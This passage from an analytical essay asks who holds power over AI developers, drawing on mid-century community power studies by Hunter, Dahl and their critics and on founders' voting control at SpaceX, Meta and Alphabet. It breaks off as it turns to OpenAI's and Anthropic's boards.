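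The figures make this plausible. In February 2024, OpenAI's staff could sell shares at a price that valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier. When the board fired Altman, outside investors considered marking the shares down to nothing. Still, the chapter presents its account of the crisis as speculation, and employees who were simply loyal to Altman, or who thought the board had behaved badly, would have made the same threat.

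The remedies it considers are subject to the same pressures. A developer could give staff more shares if it avoided accidents, but such awards usually run for about three years, and some dangers may take decades to appear. It could issue bonds that it would not have to repay if it met its social goals, but few investors would want them.

Anthropic's stock market listing tests these arguments. No bidder can outvote the co-founders, which closes the route that Hart and Zingales described, but the pressure from staff and suppliers remains. Tallarita's prediction about capital looks weaker, because investors have paid very high prices for shares in a company that warns them it may give up profits for its mission. He may have been wrong, and a developer can keep its restrictions and still raise money. Or buyers may not expect the restrictions to cost them much. Only a decision that sacrificed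 a large amount of profit would show which explanation is right.

Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School use the term "mission guardians" for people who can override investors for a public purpose and whom investors do not choose. Governance Intelligence's *OpenAI, Anthropic and the governance risks of ‘self-appointed mission guardians’* (2026) describes their concern that investors at both developers supply the money but lack the final say over how much of it goes to the mission. According to LexBlog, they found only one earlier case, the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, where they think the guardians harmed both the investors and the mission. If mission guardians are free enough to do such damage, outside pressure does not determine all their choices.

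Supporters of the united-group view can reply that much of the outside pressure comes from people's decisions, often those of the people they believe are in control. Microsoft's executives, for example, chose to make the 2023 job offer and could have backed OpenAI's board instead. The constraint on one developer is often another developer's choice. This reply is strongest for computing power and weaker for the wish of thousands of researchers to be rich, which no small group decided on. It also shows only that the companies depend on each other, and they could still be bitter rivals.

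If a developer changed leaders while its finances stayed the same, and its course then changed sharply, that would suggest that the people in charge matter. If leaders with different convictions kept ending up with the same arrangements, that would support the view that outside constraints steer developers. The record so far leans towards constraint on one important point, the need for capital. OpenAI began as a nonprofit funded by donations, and its founders created a for-profit arm once they decided that they could not keep up without far more money. Several of their colleagues then left to found Anthropic, with a stronger emphasis on safety, and before long they too were raising billions from large technology companies.

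### Full control over few choices

The rival-founders view and the outside-constraint view can both be true, because the person who makes a company's decisions may have few options. A founder may be able to overrule everyone in the company and still have only two options that keep it in business.

Rivalry between founders can remove options even when each has complete control of a developer. Suppose two such founders can each move fast or carefully. If both are careful, each gets a result worth 3. If both are fast, each gets 1. If one is fast and the other careful, the fast one gets 4 and the careful one gets 0. Each does better by moving fast whatever the other does, since 4 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0. Both therefore move fast and get 1. Both would have preferred 3, but neither could have reached it alone, even though nobody overruled them.

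A united group could escape the race by agreeing to be careful and trusting each other to keep the agreement. If developers' leaders really want a slower pace and still race, that is evidence against the strict form of the united-group view. But the example assumes they do want this. If they would choose speed even when everyone else was careful and no rival threatened, the race is not a trap, and it could equally be the common project that Mukunda described.

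Founders also differ in how much outsiders constrain them. Meta pays for its AI largely out of advertising revenue, so Zuckerberg can persist with an unpopular plan for years. Anthropic's co-founders have much less freedom because of the company's huge purchase commitments.

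## How researchers have measured power, and why their methods disagree

Choosing between these views requires finding out who has power, which is hard to observe. American social scientists argued about how to measure it from 1953 until the late 1970s. Most studied cities, which are easier to study than AI developers because councils meet in public and newspapers report on them. They still could not agree on who ran those cities.

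### Asking who has power

Floyd Hunter lost his job as a social worker in Atlanta in 1948 after he let a presidential candidate use his agency's building for a speech against segregation. He then trained as a sociologist and returned to find out where the city's policies came from. His book, *Community Power Structure* (1953), introduced what critics later called the reputational method, which identifies the powerful by asking informed people who has power.

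Domhoff's *Atlanta* describes Hunter's method. Hunter collected lists of business leaders, government officials, civic leaders and society figures, 175 names in all. Fourteen professionals who knew the city well picked the top leaders, and Hunter kept the 40 with the most votes. He managed to interview 27 of them, asking who the most important leaders were, how well they knew one another, and which two issues mattered most to the city. He put most of the same questions to 34 leaders of the black community and to 14 planners and welfare workers.

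The people Hunter interviewed largely agreed with the list. Only five people not on it received four or more nominations, and he added them. Most of the leaders owned, ran or advised the city's biggest businesses. They lived in the same neighbourhood, belonged to the same clubs and sat on one another's boards. A new policy usually began in conversation among friends at lunch or at a club. They tried the idea out on other circles and then in private discussion groups, and dropped it if they expected resistance. The Chamber of Commerce or a civic body proposed it in public only when the leaders agreed.

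Hunter thought that several overlapping circles, such as the bankers and the utility executives, took the lead on different matters in Atlanta, and that no one person or hierarchy ran the city. His interviews also showed that the answers depended on how the question was worded. A majority named the chairman of Coca-Cola as the city's most important leader, but 21 of the 27 thought the head of the electricity company would be best to lead a new policy committee, because the Coca-Cola chairman was busy with national affairs. People in AI might likewise give one name if asked who is most powerful and another if asked who could stop the release of a model.

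### Whether a reputation for power is power

Political scientists disliked both the method and the result. *Who Rules in Local Communities* (Rice, 1982) summarises four objections made by Raymond Wolfinger, who worked with Dahl. People asked to name the powerful may each have a different idea of power. They may also be wrong about who has it. A ranking does not distinguish a person with some power over everything from one with great power over a single issue, and the number of leaders depends on where the researcher cuts off the list. A list of leaders also does not show whether they are allies or enemies.

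The last objection matters most for AI. If a hundred well-informed people named Altman, Musk, Zuckerberg and Dario Amodei as the most powerful people in AI, their answers would fit the rival-founders view as well as the united-group view. Hunter partly met the objection by asking the leaders he studied how well they knew one another, but people who know each other well can still be enemies.

Hunter would have ended up with 40 leaders however widely power was spread, because he chose that number. The cut-off is less of a problem than it looks, though, because he did not choose how the votes fell. If most judges name the same few people and hardly anyone else gets a vote, informed observers see power as concentrated, however long the researcher makes the list.

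Wolfinger wanted researchers to abandon the reputational method, but the sociologist William Gamson, who had studied 54 communities in New England, thought it could be repaired. He argued that a reputation for power is a resource in its own right, because people defer to those they believe to be powerful. Mukunda's claim that politicians will fear the AI industry's campaign money, whether or not it wins elections, relies on the same idea.

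The best test of Hunter's method was a study of the same city, Atlanta, published in 1964 by M. Kent Jennings, a political scientist who was sceptical of the method. Jennings combined reputations with an examination of actual decisions. His list included 23 of the top 27 names from Hunter's study several years earlier. Most of the people with a reputation for influence had influenced at least one of the issues he studied, and those with the greatest reputations appeared to have the most influence.

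Domhoff treats Jennings's study as a complete vindication of Hunter, while Rice cites it as having found pluralism where Hunter had found an elite. Both readings are possible because the evidence supports the claim that informed people can identify who is influential, but does not establish that the influential people run the city together. Pluralists would also expect to find people who influence one issue out of several.

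### Dahl's test of a ruling elite

Dahl thought that believers in a ruling elite had made their claim too easy to defend. Dahl (1958), in *A Critique of the Ruling Elite Model*, pointed out that if the visible leaders turn out not to rule, a believer can always say that hidden leaders stand behind them. If the hidden leaders turn out not to rule either, there can be another group behind those. Dahl therefore set three conditions that anyone claiming to have found a ruling elite should meet:

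1. The supposed elite is a well-defined group, so that a researcher can say who belongs to it.
2. There is a fair sample of important decisions on which the group wanted something different from any other group that might plausibly be in charge.
3. The group regularly got its way in those decisions.

To meet these conditions, a defender of the united-group view would have to name the group's members before looking at the results. The defender would then need decisions on which the members wanted one thing and legislators, staff or the public wanted another, along with evidence of what each side wanted that does not depend on who won. Naming the members first prevents the defender from dropping one who loses, and requiring a conflict excludes cases in which the developers merely got what everybody wanted.

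The second condition is also the test's weak point. If the public, the government and the developers all want the same thing, the test cannot show whether the developers are in charge. The condition also doesn't specify who decides whether a sample is fair, which became the main complaint about Dahl's own study.

Dahl (1961) carried out that study in New Haven and published it as *Who Governs?*. He used the decisional method, which identifies the powerful by tracing who got their way in particular decisions. He examined decisions about party nominations for office, the public schools, and urban redevelopment, a federally funded programme to clear and rebuild parts of the city. On each issue, he counted as leaders the people who had successfully proposed a policy or vetoed one.

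According to Domhoff's *Who Really Ruled in Dahl's New Haven?*, Dahl also listed the city's elites, counting 238 "economic notables", such as heads of large companies and directors of banks, and 231 "social notables", families that had attended the city's debutante ball. Only 24 names were on both lists, and neither group had much part in nominations or schools. Redevelopment involved 27 times as many notables as would be expected by chance, but they were still only about a tenth of the participants. Many of these notables sat on a committee that, in Dahl's judgement, approved whatever the mayor, Richard Lee, put before it.

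Dahl concluded that New Haven had "dispersed inequalities". Before 1840, the same few families had the most money, the highest social standing and the public offices, but by the 1950s money, standing and popularity with voters tended to belong to different people. For AI developers, the similar question is whether the people who have the most of one resource also have the most of the others. Musk has great wealth, most of the votes at SpaceX and a social network he can use to reach the public. Many leading researchers have rare skills but few votes.

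Dahl rejected the idea of a secret elite partly because one would have been hard to hide. In cities where business leaders were supposed to rule covertly, researchers had found them without much trouble. In New Haven, none of the 50 prominent citizens he and his assistants interviewed hinted at such a group. This argument is reasonable for a city, where people from many backgrounds take part in decisions, but weaker for companies whose staff sign confidentiality agreements.

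Dahl compared five ways in which leaders might be related to one another, rather than only asking whether an elite existed. These patterns can also describe the relations between AI developers, and several of them fall between unity and open rivalry.

| Dahl's pattern | How leaders relate to one another | What it would mean for AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Covert integration by economic notables | Wealthy private citizens agree on policy behind the scenes | The strict united-group view, with the agreement kept private |
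| Executive-centred coalition | Allies depend on one leader more than that leader depends on them | One executive, or a head of government, holds the others together |
| Coalition of chieftains | Leaders with their own domains bargain and exchange favours | A looser united group that could dissolve when its members disagree |
| Independent sovereignties with spheres of influence | Each leader runs one domain and stays out of the others | Founders who each run a company and seldom clash |
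| Rival sovereignties fighting it out | Leaders settle conflicts through votes, courts or elections | Founders in open conflict |

Dahl found evidence of every pattern except covert integration. The two political parties behaved as rival sovereignties. On the other issues, leaders kept to separate spheres before 1953, briefly formed a coalition of chieftains, and then became an executive-centred coalition under Lee. AI developers could also be united on one issue and divided on another, and their pattern could change from year to year, so a single dispute or joint statement is weak evidence of the general pattern.

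### Issues that nobody raises

In *Two Faces of Power* (1962), the political scientist Peter Bachrach and the economist Morton Baratz objected that a researcher who traces decisions can study only matters that somebody decided. They imagined a professor who plans to attack a policy at a faculty meeting but stays silent, perhaps because he fears that colleagues will think him disloyal or that nobody will support him. The minutes would record no conflict, even though somebody's power had kept him from raising the issue.

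In *Decisions and Nondecisions* (1963), Bachrach and Baratz developed the idea of a non-decision, an issue that is kept from ever coming up for open decision. Rules, customs and shared beliefs favour some groups by making their concerns seem normal and other people's seem out of place, so the favoured groups may never have to win an argument.

Suppose a company's directors dislike 40 of its founder's proposals. They expect to lose on 30, so they say nothing about those. They contest the other ten and win five. A researcher who studied only the disputes would conclude that the founder and the board were evenly matched, but the founder got their way on 35 of the 40 proposals.

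The same problem can hide the power of those who check a founder. A founder who expects the trustees to object may drop an idea before anyone hears of it, and the trustees will then seem never to have used their power. Dahl called this kind of influence indirect, and thought New Haven's voters had a good deal of it because elected leaders constantly asked themselves what voters would accept. But he admitted he could not measure it precisely.

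Wolfinger replied that researchers can study events but not things that failed to happen. Debnam (1975), in *Nondecisions and Power*, thought that the idea of nondecisions pointed to areas researchers might have neglected, but that nobody had turned it into a usable tool. He also objected that Bachrach and Baratz had failed to separate issues that someone deliberately suppressed from issues that the general climate kept out of politics. For example, if a proposal to stop building AI never reaches the agenda, that is evidence of executives' power if they kept it off, but not if hardly anyone wants to stop.

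Matthew Crenson, another political scientist, showed in *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971) that researchers can sometimes study non-decisions by comparison. East Chicago and Gary, two neighbouring steel towns in Indiana, both had dirty air. East Chicago adopted controls in 1949, but Gary, where one company, U.S. Steel, dominated the economy, did not until 1962. The company had done little in public to oppose controls, and Crenson argued that its reputation for power had been enough to delay the issue. The towns may have differed in other ways, so the comparison suggests this explanation without proving it. If comparable AI developers faced the same risk and only one of them debated it, a researcher could ask who at the others had reason to avoid the subject.

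Steven Lukes, a political and social theorist, went further in *Power: A Radical View* (1974). He argued that people can be under someone's power without having any grievance, if the powerful have shaped what they want. A researcher who looks only for conflict, open or hidden, will miss this kind of power. On this argument, if AI companies have persuaded governments and the public that rapid development is inevitable, the general agreement to go ahead is a sign of the companies' power.

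It is hard to show that people would have wanted something else if the powerful had not influenced them. Without such evidence, a researcher could dismiss any opinion as a product of that influence. Public enthusiasm for AI might come from the companies' publicity or from people finding the products useful. The companies' leaders may also believe what they say about AI, and may have picked it up from the same books and conversations as everyone else.

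John Gaventa, who worked within Lukes's framework, looked for that evidence in an Appalachian coal-mining valley where a British-owned company held most of the land. In *Power and Powerlessness* (1980) he asked why poor residents who could vote so seldom protested. He traced the valley's history from the late nineteenth century and argued that repeated defeats had taught residents to expect nothing, so they eventually stopped making demands. His most useful idea for other researchers is to look at what people do when the power over them weakens. Little should change if they were content, so if new demands appear, their earlier silence is poor evidence of consent.

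In a small example from AI, OpenAI released former staff in May 2024, after press reports, from agreements that had discouraged them from criticising it. Staff could have lost their shares under some of the agreements. The next month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking AI companies to let staff raise concerns without retaliation. The timing suggests that the agreements had kept some criticism quiet. This is weak evidence about the whole workforce, because only 13 people signed the letter and some of them had already spoken out.

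### New Haven studied again

Domhoff re-examined New Haven in the 1970s and published the results in 1978. He had access to archives that Dahl had not used, and Dahl gave him the transcripts of the original interviews. His later article on the study makes three main criticisms.

The first concerns the lists. Dahl measured social standing by attendance at a debutante ball. Domhoff thought this was a poor measure and counted the members of three private clubs instead. This raised the share of the 238 economic notables who belonged to the social elite from about 10% to 43%, although the club families made up only about 0.8% of the county's population. At the city's largest bank, 24 of the 25 directors belonged to at least one of the clubs. Domhoff also mapped shared directorships, which linked 54 of New Haven's largest firms and all five of its main law firms.

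The two counts differed because Dahl and Domhoff defined the elite differently. Dahl's economic elite included small property owners whom the clubs would not have admitted. Some were Jewish or Italian American, and the clubs excluded nearly everyone from either group. Domhoff's measure captures a real social circle, but starting with exclusive clubs also makes a researcher more likely to find an exclusive group.

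Domhoff's second criticism is that business had little interest in two of Dahl's three issues. Most notables lived in the suburbs, which made them ineligible for party office in the city, and many sent their children to private or suburban schools. Their absence from those decisions is therefore weak evidence of what they could have done. They did care about how much the schools cost, and Domhoff points out that business people dominated the Board of Finance, which prepared the school budget. A researcher looking at who chose an eye-testing programme, one of Dahl's eight school decisions, would have missed this.

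Redevelopment was the one issue that mattered to business, and Domhoff disputed the facts about it. By his account, the Chamber of Commerce and Yale had backed the programme before Mayor Lee took office in 1954, and it began to move only after changes in federal law and state decisions that Lee did not control. The programme had received $1,018 per resident by 1972, compared with $453 in Newark and $409 in Boston. Domhoff attributed its size to Senator Prescott Bush, a Yale trustee who sat on the Senate committee in charge of the funds.

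Even Domhoff accepts that Lee and his staff devised the political strategy, and that business leaders needed them to bring the city's landowners and shopkeepers into line. When Dahl began his research in 1957, the mayor's team was almost completely in charge, and it gave little credit to those who had done the earlier groundwork. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on when the account begins. An account that begins in 1954 would show a mayor persuading reluctant businessmen, while one that begins a few years earlier would show businessmen waiting for a capable mayor.

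Accounts of AI developers' decisions have the same problem. For example, a study of a board vote on a new data centre could easily miss the people who settled the matter a year earlier by signing a contract with a chip supplier.

### Whether the method decided the answer

In *Substance and Artifact* (1966), the sociologist John Walton reviewed 33 studies of power in 55 communities. Researchers who used the reputational method tended to find that a small group held power. Those who traced decisions tended to find power divided among factions or shifting coalitions. Walton also linked method to training. Sociologists mostly asked about reputations and political scientists mostly studied decisions, so a researcher's discipline often predicted the conclusion.

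This does not prove that the methods created the findings. A researcher who already expected to find an elite might choose both the reputational method and a city that seemed to have one. The cities may also have differed, as supporters of Dahl argued when they dismissed Atlanta and Dallas as untypical Southern cities. Comparing studies by different people in different places cannot separate these explanations.

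Applying several methods to the same place is a better check, and in three such cases the results largely agreed. According to Domhoff's *Power Structure Research and the Hope for Democracy*, a 1963 study of Dallas reached the same conclusion with all three methods. Rice describes a study of two small communities in New York State where the people with a reputation for power overlapped considerably with the people active in decisions. The political scientist Clarence Stone studied two decades of urban renewal decisions in Atlanta. As Domhoff reads him, Stone confirmed Hunter's account and added the detail about government that Hunter had left out.

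Both sides agreed that a small fraction of residents made most of the decisions, so some of their dispute was about how to describe this. Robert Presthus, who tried to reconcile the two sides, remarked that sociologists had found monopoly and called it elitism, while political scientists had found oligopoly and called it by the more flattering name of pluralism.

The two sides also answered different questions, so both could be right. The encyclopedia article *Community Power Studies* explains that pluralists could show that no small elite controlled a city like New Haven, and their critics could show that poorer residents had little say there. Similarly, evidence that the leaders of AI developers fight one another counts against a united group, but it does not show that anyone outside their circle has a say.

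Stone later shifted the discussion from who defeats whom to who can combine resources to get something done, since a mayor needs investors and investors need the mayor. The encyclopedia article calls the first "power over" and the second "power to". A developer, a cloud company and a government that build a large computing site together have "power to", even if none of them could force the others to take part. Their alliance can still shut people out, because once it exists, alternatives become harder to organise.

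### How to study AI developers

In the positional method, a researcher chooses a set of organisations, lists everyone who holds a top post in them, records their backgrounds, and looks for people who hold several posts or come from the same places. The method works well on a large scale. The Who Rules America? database for 2010–11 covers 2,563 corporations, 33 think tanks, 82 large foundations, 47 private universities and 19 White House advisory committees.

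A positional study of AI would need to list the directors, senior executives, trustees and largest voting shareholders of each developer and of its main investors and suppliers. Filings provide most of this information for companies listed in the United States. Private companies disclose less, and in China even a complete list would miss some of the state's influence. The method also misses friends and consultants who have influence but hold no post, and it cannot show whether people have used the power their posts give them.

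Researchers who use the positional method tend to find support for the united-group view, because adding an organisation to their list can create ties between people but cannot remove any. If they listed only people who can outvote everyone else at a developer, they would find a few founders with hardly any shared posts, which suits the rival-founders view. If they added investors, outside directors and think-tank trustees, they would find many ties in the same industry. Researchers should therefore fix the list of organisations in advance and report how the result changes with a shorter or longer one.

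The reputational method usually has two steps, according to Nonprofit Quarterly. The researcher first asks several well-informed people who is influential. The researcher then interviews everyone who was named two or three times, and asks them to rank the others and add names. For AI, the first group would have to include people who see the industry from different sides, such as former staff of several developers, cloud and chip executives, investors, officials and journalists, in China as well as the United States. The questions would have to be specific. "Who could delay the release of a model at Google DeepMind?" would get a more useful answer than "Who is influential in AI?" The researcher should also ask which of the people named consult one another before a decision. Magazine lists of influential people in AI are no substitute, because editors choose the names and look for fame and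 achievement as well as power.

This method could reveal quiet advisers whom no filing mentions. It would probably miss people the panel has never heard of and overrate those who appear in the news. The results tend to favour the united-group view, because an interviewer who asks for the names of the powerful will get a short list, which looks like a group. To guard against this, a researcher could compare the answers of different panels, as Hunter did in Atlanta. When asked to name the city's main issues, 23 of 26 business leaders mentioned a plan for the growth of the city centre, while black leaders mentioned schools and housing. If staff, investors and officials each named different people as really running a developer, that would suggest either divided authority or widespread ignorance, and the researcher would need evidence from decisions to tell which.

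In the decisional method, a researcher picks important issues, divides each into stages, and records who proposed, who objected and who prevailed at each stage. Nelson Polsby, a student of Dahl's, suggested judging importance by how many people a decision affects, how many kinds of resources it distributes and in what amounts, and how far it changes the existing distribution. By those criteria, a decision about a major computing contract or a change in who elects the directors would matter far more than most disputes that reach the press.

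A study of AI developers would need evidence of what each party wanted before the outcome, from emails, minutes, court exhibits or interviews with both sides. Such records are scarce and come mostly from lawsuits and leaks, so the best-documented decisions are the ones that went badly wrong. The method misses issues that nobody dared to raise. Its results also tend to favour the divided-authority view, because a dispute leaves a record only when somebody was strong or angry enough to resist.

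A researcher can reduce that bias by including decisions that caused no dispute, such as routine releases and purchases, and asking the people involved whether they had considered objecting. Their answers would also help distinguish a board that agreed with a founder from one that had given up objecting.

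## Founders who hold the votes: SpaceX, Meta and Alphabet

In 2026, one or two founders can outvote all other shareholders combined at SpaceX, Meta and Alphabet, the companies behind xAI, Meta's own models and Google DeepMind. Votes are the easiest kind of power to measure, because listed American companies must publish how many their largest shareholders hold.

### How extra votes make a majority

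Founders with ten-vote shares need only a little over 9% of the stock to outvote everyone else, if all other shares carry one vote. For example, if founders own 100 million ten-vote shares and the public owns 800 million one-vote shares, the founders own about 11% of the company but cast 1,000 million of the 1,800 million votes, or about 56%.

The founders' majority shrinks if the company sells more voting shares. Another 200 million one-vote shares would leave the founders with exactly half the votes. A company can avoid this by selling non-voting shares, such as Alphabet's Class C stock.

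Ten-vote shares usually become one-vote shares when their holder sells them, which increases the voting power of founders who keep theirs. If two founders in the example each hold 50 million ten-vote shares and one sells all of them, the other's portion of the votes rises from 28% to 37%.

These arrangements have become common. Lichtenberg reported that the finance professor Jay Ritter found more than one class of stock at 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025. Ritter also found that technology companies with several classes had beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with one class had trailed them by 2.4 points. This is weak evidence that founder control helps a company, because founders with the most promising companies are best able to get investors to accept fewer votes.

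### Musk at SpaceX

SpaceX acquired xAI on 2 February 2026, and xAI had acquired the social network X in March 2025, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). SpaceX's accountants treated both as deals between companies under common control. Musk controlled the buyer and the seller in each deal, so SpaceX's purchase of xAI did not change who steers xAI.

Before SpaceX sold shares to the public in June, Musk held 85.1% of the votes, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). Fortune (2026) put his share of the votes after the sale at about 82.4%. SpaceX's *Prospectus for the public offering to retail investors* (2026), written for Europeans, gives 84.3% before and 83.6% after. These differences are too small to affect control. In August, Musk disclosed a 48.4% stake in the company, including options, according to The Standard's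 *Musk discloses 48.4pc stake in SpaceX in regulatory filing*. Someone with nearly half the stock would be hard to outvote even if all shares had equal votes.

SpaceX's charter makes that strong position certain. According to SpaceX's *S-1/A*, a later version of the same registration document, the holders of the ten-vote Class B shares elect 51% of the directors by themselves, and only they can remove Musk from the board or from his posts as chairman and chief executive. Officials who oversee public pension funds in California and New York objected in a letter that "as a mathematical matter" Musk could lose his job only by voting against himself, according to Fortune (2026).

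The charter lets Class B holders elect most of the board for as long as a single Class B share exists. If Musk sold all of his Class B shares, which are more than nine-tenths of the total, the few remaining holders would keep that right, however little of the company they owned.

SpaceX is a controlled company, meaning a listed company in which one shareholder or group can elect most of the directors. Stock exchanges exempt such companies from some rules, including the requirement that most directors be independent of the company. SpaceX told investors it would use some of these exemptions.

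Shareholders who cannot outvote a founder can sometimes sue instead, but SpaceX has made that difficult too. They would usually bring a derivative suit, in which a shareholder sues directors or officers on the company's behalf. SpaceX requires anyone who brings one to hold at least 3% of its shares, alone or with others, which would have cost about $53 billion at the offer price. This requirement relies on a 2025 Texas law, Senate Bill 29. Truth on the Market's *SpaceX and the New Geography of Corporate Governance* (2026) explains that the same law lets companies waive jury trials and narrow shareholders' rights to inspect records. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Maps Texas Strategy to Dodge Securities Class Actions* points out that controlled companies can expect derivative suits more than any other kind, and that Musk is often a defendant in them.

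A shareholder who does sue has to follow a fixed order of venues:

1. The shareholder must go to the Texas Business Court, a state court for commercial disputes.
2. If another court refuses to send the case there, a private arbitrator decides it.
3. If a court rules that it cannot force the shareholder into arbitration, the case goes to the federal court in Houston.
4. If that court lacks jurisdiction, the case goes to the state courts of Harris County, Texas.

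Shareholders cannot combine their claims in a class action in any of these venues, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *SpaceX Becomes the First Major IPO Issuer* (2026), and they give up the right to a jury. An investor who lost a few thousand dollars would therefore have little reason to sue.

Only one other company, also in Texas, had adopted a mandatory arbitration clause by May 2026, according to *Delaware Law Permits Companies to Adopt Mandatory Arbitration Clauses* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026). Supporters think class actions force companies to settle regardless of the merits, while opponents think the clauses would wreck a working system of private enforcement. The article argues that Delaware law also allows the clauses, so OpenAI and Anthropic could adopt them. Parts of SpaceX's arrangement may not survive a challenge. A federal court has upheld another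 Texas company's minimum ownership requirement for bringing suits, but SpaceX acknowledged that judges had yet to test its position that a state court can hear claims that federal law reserves for federal courts.

Musk has more freedom at SpaceX than he had at Tesla, his listed car company, where he has faced shareholder lawsuits and campaigns for his dismissal, as Mint reported. SpaceX's charter allows him to own competing businesses and to take opportunities to those businesses before offering them to SpaceX.

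### Zuckerberg at Meta, Page and Brin at Alphabet

On 1 April 2026, Zuckerberg held 99.8% of Meta's ten-vote shares and 60.8% of all its votes, according to Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026). He owned about 13.5% of the company, based on the share counts in Meta's quarterly report from the same month.

Meta classed 11 of its 12 board nominees as independent, meaning that they have no important ties to the company, but Zuckerberg's votes alone were enough to elect all 12. The board opposed a shareholder proposal to end the two-class share structure, arguing that the structure lets directors and managers focus on the long term. It also opposed a proposal to publish the voting results for each class of share, which would have shown how many of the other shareholders disagreed with Zuckerberg.

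Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold a majority of Alphabet's votes only when combined. On 6 April 2026, Page held 27.4% and Brin 25.3%, a total of 52.7%, according to Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026). If they disagreed, Page would need slightly under half of everyone else's votes to win, and Brin slightly over half. *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, a shareholder proposal published by PRI, put their ownership at less than 11% of the stock.

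At Alphabet's annual meeting in June 2026, a proposal to give each share one vote received about 31% of the votes. Excluding insiders' votes, support was an estimated 96%. The founders opposed the proposal and it failed, an unusually clear example of their power to overrule outside investors.

| Parent company | Who holds the votes | Part of the stock | Part of the votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX (xAI) | Elon Musk | 48.4%, with options | About 82% |
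| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | About 13.5% | 60.8% |
| Alphabet (Google DeepMind) | Larry Page and Sergey Brin | Under 11% | 52.7% |
| Microsoft | No controlling holder | n/a | n/a |

Unlike Musk and Zuckerberg, Page and Brin do not run the company they control. They sit on the board and draw salaries of $1 a year, while Sundar Pichai, who holds less than 1% of the votes, is chief executive. They could replace Pichai if they both agreed, but they have not. This may mean that he makes his own decisions, or that he avoids decisions he knows they would reject.

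Renta (2025), in *Who Will Control AI?*, a critique for the campaign group Americans for Financial Reform, argued that recent changes in state law had made such founders still harder to hold to account. In Renta's account, Musk and Zuckerberg each threatened to move their companies' legal homes out of Delaware, and in 2025 the state then made it easier for insiders to escape scrutiny over deals in which they had a personal interest. Renta overstated Page and Brin's share of Alphabet's votes as 90%, when they hold about 90% of its ten-vote shares. The Delaware episode fits both the united-group view and the rival-founders view, because two founders could have made the same threat and received the same benefit without ever speaking to each other.

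### A laboratory inside a larger company

Researchers who run a laboratory inside one of these companies have almost no votes, and DeepMind's founders failed to negotiate more independence from Google. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman sold their London company to Google in 2014, and DeepMind's leaders then spent years in talks over its independence. According to The Wall Street Journal, which revealed the talks in May 2021, one idea was a legal structure of the kind that nonprofits use. The founders thought no single company should control AI as powerful as what they were trying to build. Google ended the talks that spring, and DeepMind remained an ordinary subsidiary.

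DeepMind had some influence, since its researchers were scarce and could have left. But it lost hundreds of millions of pounds a year, and Alphabet had recently written off about £1.1 billion of its debt. DeepMind could not change its legal form without its owner's consent, so Google could refuse without winning an argument or a vote. Any parent company could have done the same, whoever controlled it. Page and Brin's votes may have had little to do with the refusal, since they had handed the running of Alphabet to Pichai in December 2019.

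Hassabis remained influential after the failure. In 2023, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, and put Hassabis in charge of both. He gained a much larger organisation and more computing power, but Google can still overrule or replace him.

Zuckerberg's 2025 reorganisation of Meta's AI work shows how quickly a controlling founder can change a laboratory's direction. Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new laboratory. Yann LeCun, who had founded Meta's AI research group and doubted that language models would lead to human-level intelligence, could not keep Meta on the course he preferred, and he left by the end of the year to start his own company.

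### Microsoft

Nobody at Microsoft has the voting control that Musk and Zuckerberg have at their companies. Microsoft has no shares with extra votes, and its largest shareholders are all fund managers that each hold less than a tenth of the stock. The board can therefore dismiss Satya Nadella, and shareholders elect the directors every year. In practice, Nadella and his board have the kind of control that Berle and Means described. Suleyman now leads Microsoft's AI work, so he again runs a laboratory whose parent company can overrule him.

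Large fund managers have a small percentage of the votes at the founder-controlled companies too. BlackRock, the largest outside shareholder listed by both Meta and Alphabet, casts 2.8% of the votes at Meta and 2.5% at Alphabet. This is a problem for the loose form of the united-group view, because shared investors could persuade the founders of these two companies but not outvote them.

### The Chinese developers

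Some Chinese founders also control their companies. Baidu's co-founder Robin Li holds shares with ten votes each and casts more than half the votes. Corporate records in early 2025 showed that Liang Wenfeng controlled about 84% of DeepSeek. Alibaba's shares have equal votes, but a partnership made up mostly of senior managers has the right to nominate most of the directors. Ren Zhengfei, who founded Huawei, owns less than 1% of it but can veto certain major decisions.

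The Chinese state can overrule the founder of any Chinese AI developer without owning a share. In November 2020, regulators stopped the stock market listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's payments affiliate, two days before trading was to begin. Jack Ma, who controlled Ant, had criticised financial regulators in a speech the previous month. He gave up control in January 2023. AI developers must also register public chatbots with China's internet regulator before launching them. Ma's case shows that a founder's control in China lasts only as long as the state tolerates it. It is weaker evidence that officials choose what developers build, since stopping a company is easier than directing its research.

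### What the votes settle

Outside shareholders cannot force out Musk or Zuckerberg, or Page and Brin while the two agree, because these founders hold a majority of the votes at their companies. The founders can also replace any director who resists them. SpaceX's shares had fallen by nearly a third by the end of July 2026. A hired chief executive might have lost the job after such a fall, but Musk kept more than 82% of the votes throughout.

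Voting control does not guarantee that the founder's plans will work. SpaceX has no employment agreements that bind its key staff for a fixed term, so they can leave whenever a rival makes a better offer. Fortune reported that SpaceX had already committed more than three-quarters of the roughly $80 billion it hoped to raise, mostly to repay debts, which left less than $18 billion for building AI infrastructure. One of SpaceX's largest sources of income is Anthropic, a rival developer that agreed to pay it $1.25 billion a month for computing power.

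Even a founder with staff and money still needs permits. SpaceX plans to put AI computers in orbit, perhaps as early as 2028, and listed delays in obtaining launch licences among the main risks to investors. Musk can order the satellites without asking another shareholder, but he needs a licence from the Federal Aviation Administration to launch them.

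## Boards chosen by a foundation or a trust: OpenAI and Anthropic

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has a founder who can outvote everyone else, as Musk can at SpaceX. The OpenAI Foundation appoints all of OpenAI's directors, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of Anthropic's. Both bodies are meant to protect their company's mission, and how much control they have depends partly on who picks their members and who can remove them.

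### OpenAI's two boards

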